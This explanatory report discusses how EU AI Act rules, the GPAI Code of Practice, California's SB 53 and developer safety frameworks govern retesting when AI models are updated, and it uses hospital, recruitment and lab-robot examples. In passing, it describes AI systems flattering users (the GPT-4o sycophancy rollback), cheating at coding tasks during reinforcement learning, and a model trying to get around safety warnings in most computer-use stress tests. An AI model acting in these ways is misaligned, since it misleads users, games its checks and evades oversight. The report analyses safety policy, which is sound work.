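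In one variant, the retailer uses the system only for outside applicants, but for every job it advertises. The software and data stay the same. Whether this changes the intended purpose probably depends on how the vendor described that purpose. The new jobs may fall within it if the vendor assessed the tool for "recruitment in retail companies", but not if the vendor named entry-level jobs. The difference matters in practice because evidence that a tool ranks shop assistants fairly is poor evidence about how it ranks accountants.

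In another case, the department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. This is routine maintenance, but each retraining may slightly change how well the model performs for different demographic groups. Several changes in the same direction might be harmful even if one alone would not be. A plan made in advance is most useful here, because the vendor knows the data will age and can specify how much change is acceptable.

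The department might also leave the model unchanged and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides. The vendor must have expected customers to use these settings, which is an argument against calling this a substantial modification. But it may have tested only the default values. Suppose that 10 out of 100 men and 10 out of 100 women score above the old cut-off, while 40 men and 25 women score above the new one. The shortlist is no longer balanced, although nobody has changed any code or training data. The vendor should probably test the whole range of settings it allows, or narrow the range.

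In the last variant, the vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor was already the provider, so the only question is whether the tool needs a new assessment. This case is likely to be common, because leading developers now release new versions within months of each other. The model developer's safety tests won't help the vendor much, since they rarely measure how a model ranks applicants for a shop job.

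The vendor can foresee that it will want to swap models and can specify which tests any replacement must pass, even though it can't foresee how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. It isn't clear that this would be enough to keep a swap from counting as a substantial modification. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn, and swapping one model for another is not obviously learning. The vendor would have to argue that it had "planned" the swap within the meaning of Article 3(23), and an authority might object that the vendor had planned only the tests.

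Many companies test an update by giving it to some users and comparing the results with those of the old version. Schnurr notes that a regulator could see this either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate route for such tests, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

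### A hospital where one update disturbs other systems

The CERRE paper's hardest case involves four high-risk systems in a hospital. Each comes from a different vendor, and each has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
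- System C watches for patients whose condition gets worse after surgery. It uses tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients, and looser ones for low-risk patients so that staff don't get too many false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from System C's results.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores that Systems B and C receive no longer mean what they did when their vendors validated those systems.

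An example with invented numbers shows how this could hurt a patient. Suppose System C treats anyone with a risk above 10% as high-risk. The old version of System A gave a frail 80-year-old a risk of 12%, and the new version gives 8%. The new figure may well be more accurate. But System C now applies its looser alarm limits to this patient, and its vendor tested those limits on patients whom the old version scored below 10%, few of whom were like this one. If the patient gets worse, the alarm may come later than it would have before the update, and System D might then discharge the patient too early.

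No one has modified System C, so its vendor has no duty to assess it again. The vendor of System A has followed its plan. Each system may still match its documentation exactly, even though the combination has become more dangerous. An FAA engineer would probably list Systems B and C as affected areas, but Article 3(23) applies to a change to *an* AI system and does not obviously cover the effects of that change on other systems.

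Schnurr points to the Act's rules on monitoring after release and to the written agreements between suppliers and providers, but does not offer a solution. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but perhaps only after some patients had received late alarms. The written agreements may not apply, because the hospital connected the systems, and the vendor of System A might not regard itself as a supplier to the vendor of System C. As a simple precaution, System A's plan could require a warning to everyone who uses its scores, and the hospital could rerun its tests of the whole chain before accepting the update. The Act has few rules on how companies should notify one another, so the hospital would be wise to require notification in its contracts.

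### Where should regulators draw the line?

Schnurr wants the definition to exclude routine updates as a rule. He argues that if regulators interpret it too broadly, companies will put off improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. His paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition. CERRE discloses the members' involvement and states that they are not responsible for the contents. The argument is still reasonable, and aircraft manufacturers make the same one about safety improvements to old designs.

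Schnurr also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, even if none was substantial alone. This resembles the FAA's running total of past changes. It would help with the retrained recruitment tool, whose bias might grow a little each year. He adds that regulators should weigh the benefit against the extra work for companies.

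The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, and separate ones on Article 25. Schnurr recommends that they include lists of changes that do and don't qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. He also recommends that they cover changes to tools, system prompts, safety filters and human oversight as well as the model. Under draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has a very similar definition, the questions for a software update are whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

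As of late November 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published even a draft of its guidelines on substantial modification. Its related guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due on 2 February. The Commission released a draft of those on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*) and had not adopted a final version as of 20 November, according to Legal 500. Until the guidelines on modification appear, a provider deciding what to include in its first assessment has to guess how regulators will read the definition.

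### Older systems that escape the rules

Article 111(2) of the Act also grandfathers high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply. Those rules cover such a system only if its design later changes significantly, though the Act's outright prohibitions apply regardless. Unlike an aircraft with an old certification basis, which had to meet the rules of its day, a grandfathered AI system need never have met any of the Act's high-risk requirements.

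The July 2026 amendment postponed these requirements, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to Duball. The amendment also moved the grandfathering cut-off, which had been 2 August 2026 for both kinds of high-risk system.

| Kind of high-risk system | Requirements originally due | Requirements now due, and cut-off for grandfathering |
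|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay can therefore exempt a system indefinitely. A recruitment tool launched in the 16 months after August 2026 would have had to comply under the old text, but now it doesn't have to unless its design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it.

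Under the preamble to the amendment, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027, it can sell thousands of identical copies in later years without meeting the new requirements. This works well enough for machines built to a fixed design, but software vendors rarely sell the same version for years, and the preamble is inconsistent about small updates. It grants the exemption "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but then makes full compliance depend on a "significant change". Article 111(2) also requires a significant change, so a system should keep its exemption after a minor update.

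Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to a grandfathered system, which may never have had that assessment. Regulators would presumably have to compare the system's risks and purpose before and after the change instead.

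Legal 500 cautions companies against launching early just to get the exemption, since a later significant change would bring the system under the Act anyway. This risk is greater for vendors that rely on another company's language model, because if the developer withdraws the model, they have to replace it or stop selling the product, and the replacement might be a significant change. A vendor that controls its own model can keep the exemption by leaving its system unchanged, even when a newer version would be safer.

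## What does the law require when a developer updates its own model?

When a developer trains its own general-purpose model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much the developer changes it. The developer remains the provider and keeps a provider's duties for every later version. If the model has systemic risk, these duties include continuing to assess that risk. An update can therefore require a full risk assessment even though it doesn't create a new model. The developer is the first to judge whether an update requires one.

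### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission explains this rule in its guidelines on a model's "lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The one-third threshold applies only when another company modifies the model, so a developer that exceeds it while updating its own model doesn't create a new one.

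Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and adds $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP of reinforcement learning over the next two years. The result still counts as the same model, even though two thirds of the computation came after pre-training. If another company had done this extra training, it would normally have become the provider of a modified model after adding $10^{26}$ FLOP.

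The AI Office's draft guidelines had a different rule, under which a company could have created a new model by modifying its own, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text.

The Commission changed its approach because developers derive models from one another in many ways, for instance by merging the weights of several models or by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so the Commission reads the word "model" broadly.

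This doesn't settle whether a small model that a developer distils from a large one belongs to the large model's lifecycle or begins its own. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the difficulties but doesn't say which answer it prefers.

The version number doesn't matter under the lifecycle rule. A model that receives further training remains the same model even if the developer calls it version 6, while a new pre-training run produces a new model even if the developer keeps the old product name. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened, since developers may not disclose how they made a new version. The pre-training run is a fixed starting point, a little like the reference type design proposed for aircraft, but the Commission doesn't measure how far later versions differ from it.

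### Duties that continue after release

The provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and keep applying its copyright policy. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission also expects the provider to carry out ongoing checks, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

A developer must also keep counting the computation used on its model. If its updates take the total past $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, it must notify the Commission. Another company could take the model past the same threshold without becoming a provider.

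A developer that has persuaded the Commission not to class such a model as having systemic risk must notify the Commission again if any fact behind that decision changes substantially. An update that made the model much more capable would presumably count as such a change.

The lifecycle rule also affects when providers of older models must comply. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and the Commission writes that this covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer could therefore update a model from May 2025 several times, and the newest version would apparently keep the later deadline. A weaker model from a new pre-training run would have to comply from its release. Claude Opus 4.1 would also have the later deadline if, as seems likely, Anthropic made it by training Opus 4 further. But the delay ends on a fixed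 date, unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems, which can last indefinitely.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and request measures as drastic as a recall. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Code of Practice

The Act contains little detail on how to keep assessing a model as it changes. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code from July 2025, which providers can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed.

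A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the law, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and those in the Code. The Commission warns that these developers may get more requests for information, including about how they have modified their models.

Independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by these experts, who assumed that the duties for models with systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

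### Which parts of an old assessment can stand?

Measure 1.2 of the chapter sets out two levels of assessment. Throughout the model's lifecycle, the developer runs light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it has chosen and justified beforehand. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, or a decision to give the model new tools or let more people use it. If these tests, or incidents or monitoring after release, give cause for concern, the developer must test more widely or carry out the full process.

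In the full process, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must complete this process before first putting a model on the market, and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated report.

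The full process is much more demanding than the light tests. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless an exemption applies. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most kinds of evaluation. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 ten weeks apart, and an evaluation of that length would take up about 40% of the interval.

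Under the Code, the assessment must also cover the risk from the model's most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no protections, and any other versions in wide use.

Developers don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so they can reuse some safety claims, but they get little guidance on which ones. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which isn't specific enough to determine whether an old test result applies to new weights.

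A literature review on how attackers obtain pathogens doesn't depend on the model, so an update can't make it out of date. But the result of a trial in which people tried to plan an attack with the model's help depends heavily on the model. To keep that result, the developer should have a specific reason to believe the update didn't change the kind of help the model gives. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects that appear nowhere in the training data, so it isn't enough that the new data had nothing to do with biology.

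### When must the developer update its report?

A developer that signs the Code records its reasoning in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer therefore has to write down some assumptions that usually go unstated.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives these examples:

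- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, its tendencies or what it can access have changed materially, or will do so. The causes might be further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
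- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because researchers have found much better ways to test models.

These grounds include changes that the one-third test ignores, such as new tools and longer reasoning. A developer could also need a new assessment without changing its model, for example because someone has invented a better test for deception.

If a developer deliberately changes its model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the full assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so after it learns of the problem.

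The AI Office doesn't have to approve the result. The developer sends it the updated report within five working days of confirming the report internally. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 working days. People may therefore already be using the updated model when the AI Office first sees the complete argument that it is safe.

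The glossary doesn't define "materially", so a developer might decide that a small gain in coding ability isn't material and release the update without a full assessment. Even if it is right about the coding, the model's other behaviour could have changed materially, as the experiment by Wang and colleagues on cheating at coding tasks suggests. Light tests at the trigger points might catch such a change, but the developer chooses both the tests and the trigger points.

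The Model Report must also describe the developer's plans for the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. Similar plans let makers of medical software avoid a new application for each change, but describing a change in a Model Report doesn't exempt it from assessment.

### A fresh report every six months

For the most capable models a developer has on the market, the Code also requires an updated report at least every six months, based on the full process. This limits how long small updates can accumulate without a full assessment. The developer can skip the six-monthly update in three cases:

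- The model's abilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one for every systemic risk.

The FAA adds up past changes of the same kind, whereas the six-month rule covers all changes together, related or not. The FAA's method has the advantage of applying to an aircraft however old it is. The six-month rule stops applying to a language model once it is no longer among its developer's most capable, even if many people still use it and the developer is still changing it.

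### Safe reference models

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer can do less if its model is no more dangerous than an accepted model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer compares the two separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on the risk of biological weapons but not on the risk of cyberattacks. Because the comparison is between single versions, a developer can compare an update with an earlier version of the same model or with a different model.

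A model can serve as a safe reference for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It was on the market before the EU published the chapter on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, the developer has completed the full process and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and protections. The Code takes this for granted if the developer made the model itself. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
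3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The first condition is lenient toward older models. A model from June 2025 can support safety claims about later models even if it never went through the full process. Only the third condition protects against a bad choice of reference model, and it depends on someone having found a problem. This weakness matters less as models improve, because a developer can't rely on an old reference model when its new model is clearly more capable.

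The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. After looking for risks again, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. On up-to-date, light benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. This applies to benchmarks of general ability and to those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
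3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

The benchmark condition excludes most upgrades. Developers usually release a new version because it is better, and a clear rise in general ability disqualifies it for every risk, even if its abilities in biology have not improved. Appendix 2 is more useful for smaller and cheaper models, and for updates that change a model's tone or speed.

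A developer whose model qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to run its own evaluations, and its report must explain how both models meet their conditions.

### A smaller model and a laboratory assistant

Suppose a developer's large model passed a full assessment in January, and in May the developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper model from a new pre-training run. This is a new model, so the developer must carry out the full process, but it can use the January model as a reference when assessing the risk from biological weapons.

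The large model scores 71% on a test of general ability and 48% on a test of biology relevant to weapons. The small one scores 63% and 41%. It has the same safety training and filters, has no new tools, and refuses harmful requests just as often. The developer looks for risks again and finds no new way for the model to help with a biological attack. The small model is therefore "similarly safe or safer" for biological weapons, and the developer can skip outside evaluation for that risk.

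The small model might still fail for cyberattacks, even if it scores lower on every test. If it is cheap enough for an attacker to run thousands of copies at once, the developer may foresee a kind of attack that wasn't practical with the large model.

In August the same developer connects its large model to laboratory robots so that the model can plan and carry out experiments. The developer hasn't trained the model further, and its scores are still 71% and 48%. But the January assessment assumed that a person would have to do the laboratory work by hand. The developer can now foresee the model doing that work for someone who lacks the skill, which is a materially different way of causing harm.

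The August version therefore fails the first condition, although its benchmark scores are identical to the reference model's. The new equipment is also a material change under Measure 7.6. The developer must complete a full assessment before release and must include outside evaluators unless it has searched for qualified ones and found none. It can probably keep the January results on what the model knows about pathogens, because the weights haven't changed.

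### How reliable are these comparisons?

A benchmark may be too imprecise to show that a new model is no more capable than an old one. The creative biology scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, for example, differed by only 0.01, but each had a margin of 0.09. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is

$$\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.13.$$

Opus 4.1's true score could therefore be about 0.14 higher than Opus 4's. Without a required safety margin, a developer could make two models look alike by using a cruder test. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be, so a developer and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether such a result is good enough.

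A second weakness is that the benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure what a model can do, while fine-tuning can also change what it tends to do. The third condition requires the developer to consider differences in tendencies, but only those it knows of, and a developer that hasn't retested for deception may not know of any. The reference to "other reasonable grounds" could close this gap in some cases. For example, if a developer finds that its model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, published experiments give it good reason to suspect wider changes in behaviour.

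The Code also doesn't clearly prevent a developer from comparing each new model only with the one before it. A model that qualifies as similarly safe has arguably completed the full process, in a shortened form, and could then become the reference for the next model. The developer could disregard a minor increase at every step. A careful developer would compare every version with the one that had the most thorough assessment.

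A reference model can also lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks were greater than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or do all the work it skipped for the newer model. Six months is a long time compared with the weeks or months between releases.

Other duties may require the developer to act sooner. The glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute includes safe reference models among "similar models", so a serious incident involving the reference model is also a ground for updating the newer model's report within a reasonable time. If the newer model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must take appropriate measures, such as adding protections and, if necessary, restricting or withdrawing it.

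### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The total includes operations from the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, if the original training took $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and later training adds $2 \times 10^{25}$, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, and the law covers the model.

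In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This wording seems to focus on how much the developer has changed the model, whereas Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code depends on whether the argument for the model's safety still holds. A short training run that weakened a model's refusals would be a strong reason to update the report that the Code requires. The same run is less certain to make the model "substantially modified" in California, especially if the model's abilities stayed the same.

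## How do developers decide how much to retest an updated model?

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer choose its own trigger points for retesting, and the AI Office doesn't approve updates before people use them. How much retesting an update gets therefore depends largely on what developers have promised in their own policies and what they do when a release is due.

The largest developers publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Each developer describes in its framework which abilities would be dangerous, when it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Developers write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

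### Effective compute

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of training. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. Suppose a developer uses three times as much computation as before, and has also found techniques that make each FLOP three times as productive. Then

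$$\text{growth in effective compute} = 3 \times 3 = 9.$$

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same figures to illustrate a year of progress. At that ninefold annual pace, a fourfold increase takes $\log 4 / \log 9 \approx 0.63$ years, or about seven and a half months.

Effective compute is an attractive measure because it counts both ways a developer can make a model more capable: using more computation and training more cleverly. But developers can't measure it directly. They have to estimate how much computation their old methods would have needed to produce the new model, and the estimate depends on which tests they use for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with their compute-equivalent gains, which were enormous on some tests and zero on others.

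Fine-tuning is especially hard to express this way, which is a good reason to set a time limit as well. Three months is a crude proxy for how much a model has improved, but a developer can't dispute whether three months have passed.

Anthropic loosened both triggers in October 2024. It stopped counting post-training toward the fourfold increase, and it allowed six months of post-training improvements to accumulate before requiring a full assessment. Anthropic (2026) explains the longer interval on a page about the policy's history. Its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline because the testers had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model, and Anthropic didn't want a short deadline to force rushed and worse tests. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

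This argument is fair, because a test that fails to bring out what a model can do is weak evidence of safety, even if it is run on time. An Anthropic employee, replying to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post critical of the revision, conceded that the tests had significantly understated the model's abilities. The employee added that the model was so far below the danger thresholds that better tests wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

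*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects mainly to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's promise to check whether a full assessment was due. Because the word sets no deadline, the post argues that Anthropic should instead have committed to a full assessment at least every six months.

One strength of the 2024 version was that Anthropic measured both triggers from the last full assessment, whatever it had released since. Three updates that each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6 would have reached the threshold together, because $1.6^3 \approx 4.1$, although none would have done so alone. The FAA's running total works in much the same way.

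Anthropic was using these triggers when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. Less than three months had passed since Opus 4, and Anthropic judged the gain in effective compute to be less than fourfold, so its policy didn't require a full assessment. Anthropic ran the shortened set of tests voluntarily.

### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4, from July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some it uses only internally.

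Between these reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis of a single model when it releases one that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It will also publish such an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment or from automating research.

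The policy has no number for "significantly". Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a danger threshold, and its recent experience supports this. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed its threshold for automating AI research, but called the assessments behind such decisions "more subjective than we would like". A precise trigger is of little use if the developer can't measure the quantity it depends on. But an outsider who doubted the old claim could have asked for the estimate and compared it with four, and now there is no such figure to ask for.

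Anthropic has also changed what it compares a new model with. It used to measure changes from the last full assessment, but now it compares the new model with all those whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards. If every release comes with a system card that covers these risks, each release joins the models that the next one is compared with.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new version is 20% more capable than the last and that Anthropic set the threshold for a significant increase at 50%. After three releases the model would be 73% more capable than the original, since $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$, yet no version would be significantly more capable than its predecessor.

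The Risk Reports limit this problem because they require Anthropic to account for all its public models at least every six months, including those developed through a series of small updates. Anthropic might not have to rerun every test, since its own rules let it analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. Opus 4.6 did, so Anthropic wrote one, even though the version number had risen by only 0.1. This kind of commitment is harder to avoid through a series of small updates, because each new model is compared with Opus 4.5 rather than with its immediate predecessor.

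### Distance from a danger threshold

OpenAI's framework, revised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to a new or updated release that could plausibly reach a level of danger for which OpenAI doesn't already have safeguards. It covers an incremental update if the gain in ability is unexpectedly large. The framework classes dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In biology, for example, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

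The amount of retesting depends on how close the updated model is to a threshold. The size of the change matters only because it affects that distance. A model far below the threshold may need no retesting even after a large improvement, while one just below it may need a full assessment after a small improvement. This approach is sensible because it directs testers' time to assessments whose results could change a decision.

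To know that an update has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, though, OpenAI needs to know roughly what the update can do, which is what the tests are meant to find out. Unexpectedly large gains are especially hard to catch, because a developer that expects no gain has little reason to look for one. OpenAI can avoid this circularity by running inexpensive automated tests on every update, and its recent system cards suggest that it usually does.

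Google DeepMind began with a rule much like Anthropic's. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, but the best-known withdrawal of an update was over sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later.

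According to the account OpenAI published in early May, it had tested the update before release. Its automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the test results and user data over the testers' impressions. One probable cause of the sycophancy was that OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

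OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the measurements looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what testers noticed in conversation.

Rerunning all of GPT-4o's earlier tests would not have prevented this mistake, because none of them measured what went wrong. A retesting policy is incomplete if it only determines how many old tests a developer repeats. OpenAI later added mental health, with GPT-5.1, to the tests it runs before every release, including conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions.

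### What OpenAI reran for GPT-5.6 in August 2026

The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling GPT-5.6 Luna shows how these decisions look in practice, because OpenAI gave a reason for each test it left out. It made a separate decision for each area of risk:

| Area | What OpenAI did | Its reason for doing less than a full retest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, mental health, jailbreaks, factual errors | Ran tests on the August models | None needed |
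| Biology | Ran six of seven tests | The seventh could not change the classification |
| Cybersecurity | Ran tests on near-final copies | No new training aimed at cyber abilities after those copies |
| AI self-improvement | Ran no tests | Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July version |
| Safeguards against misuse | Kept those from the July release | The danger classifications were the same |

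The reason in biology is the strongest. OpenAI has three tests for the Critical level, and a model has to exceed the threshold on at least two to reach it. Sol scored 5.27% against a threshold of 30% on predicting which proteins will bind to a target, and 12.55% against 90% on designing DNA sequences. The third test, about the protein shells of viruses, could no longer affect the outcome. OpenAI didn't have to assume that the August model was like the July one, so it wasn't relying on an inherited safety claim.

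Still, it skipped the virus test, the most informative of the three. The July version had scored 0.529 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600, and was far from the threshold on the other two. If Sol's abilities in biology are approaching the Critical level, an observer would expect to see it first on the virus test.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested copies from late in training and assumed that the results also applied to the final models. It reported no further training "designed to advance cyber capabilities". Training can change abilities and behaviour that it wasn't designed to change, as the experiments with insecure code showed. But the copies were close to the final models, so the risk is probably modest.

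Self-improvement is the clearest case of a claim inherited from an earlier version. The August version of Sol scored about as well as the July version on several general tests, and the July version had been below the High level, so OpenAI concluded that the August version was too. OpenAI's update doesn't give the July version's distance below that level. A general comparison is enough if the distance was large, but if it was small, a slight gain in a skill that matters for self-improvement could have brought the August version up to High without changing its general scores much.

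### Which old version should the new one be compared with?

OpenAI used two baselines for the August version of Sol. It compared the model's dangerous abilities with those of the July version, and its everyday safety with that of the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol was replacing in ChatGPT.

There is a good reason for this, since ChatGPT users had been talking to GPT-5.5 Instant and a fair question is whether the replacement treats them worse. But the choice of baseline can decide whether a change looks like progress. In one test, an automated user who talks about self-harm holds a long conversation with the model, and OpenAI measures the share of replies that comply with its policies:

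| Version | Acceptable replies about self-harm |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at release | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

Sol is an improvement on May, but unacceptable replies have tripled since June, from 3.3% to 9.9%, which OpenAI reported as a statistically significant regression. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

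OpenAI released the update anyway. A trial with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and OpenAI promised to monitor the model and investigate why the trial and the simulated conversations gave different results. The trial result may turn out to be right, but it deserves some suspicion after GPT-4o, when a trial with users also looked fine. Only a small share of ChatGPT conversations are about self-harm, so a trial has to be very large to detect that the replies in them have become somewhat worse. OpenAI uses simulated conversations because such problems are hard to find by watching ordinary use.

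Sol also did worse than the June model on gore and on forbidden sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an additional filter outside the model to keep graphic material from users. ChatGPT may still be safe in this respect, but its safety now depends more on the filter.

### Can a small model rely on a larger one's tests?

Developers often release a smaller, cheaper model alongside their best one. They may be tempted to base the small model's assessment on the large one's, because if the large model can't help anyone build a weapon, a weaker model presumably can't either.

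Anthropic decides how much to test a new model partly by comparing it with its more capable existing models. In June 2026, it noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not extend the limit of what those models could already do. A month later, it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It still tested both new models.

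This argument's reliance on overall capability is a weak point, because dangers come from specific capabilities. A model that is slightly worse than a related model on average can be better at one task, particularly if the developer trained it for that task. The Opus 5 upgrade, for example, brought gains in coding and computer use, which could both matter for cyberattacks.

A bigger problem is that the argument works only for abilities. A weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved, as OpenAI's GPT-6 family illustrates. OpenAI published its safety information about GPT-6 Sol as an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a larger model in the family. Later figures in Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* show that Astra failed a stress test of safe computer use 2.4% of the time and Sol 17.4%. Astra tried to get around warnings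 in 17.4% of cases and Sol in 64.4%. A customer who bought the cheaper Sol after reading that Astra usually respects warnings would have been badly misled.

Anthropic also inferred one model's behaviour from another's when it released Fable 5. It had tested the alignment of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5's to be similar. Here the inference is much safer because, as Anthropic pointed out, the two are the same underlying model.

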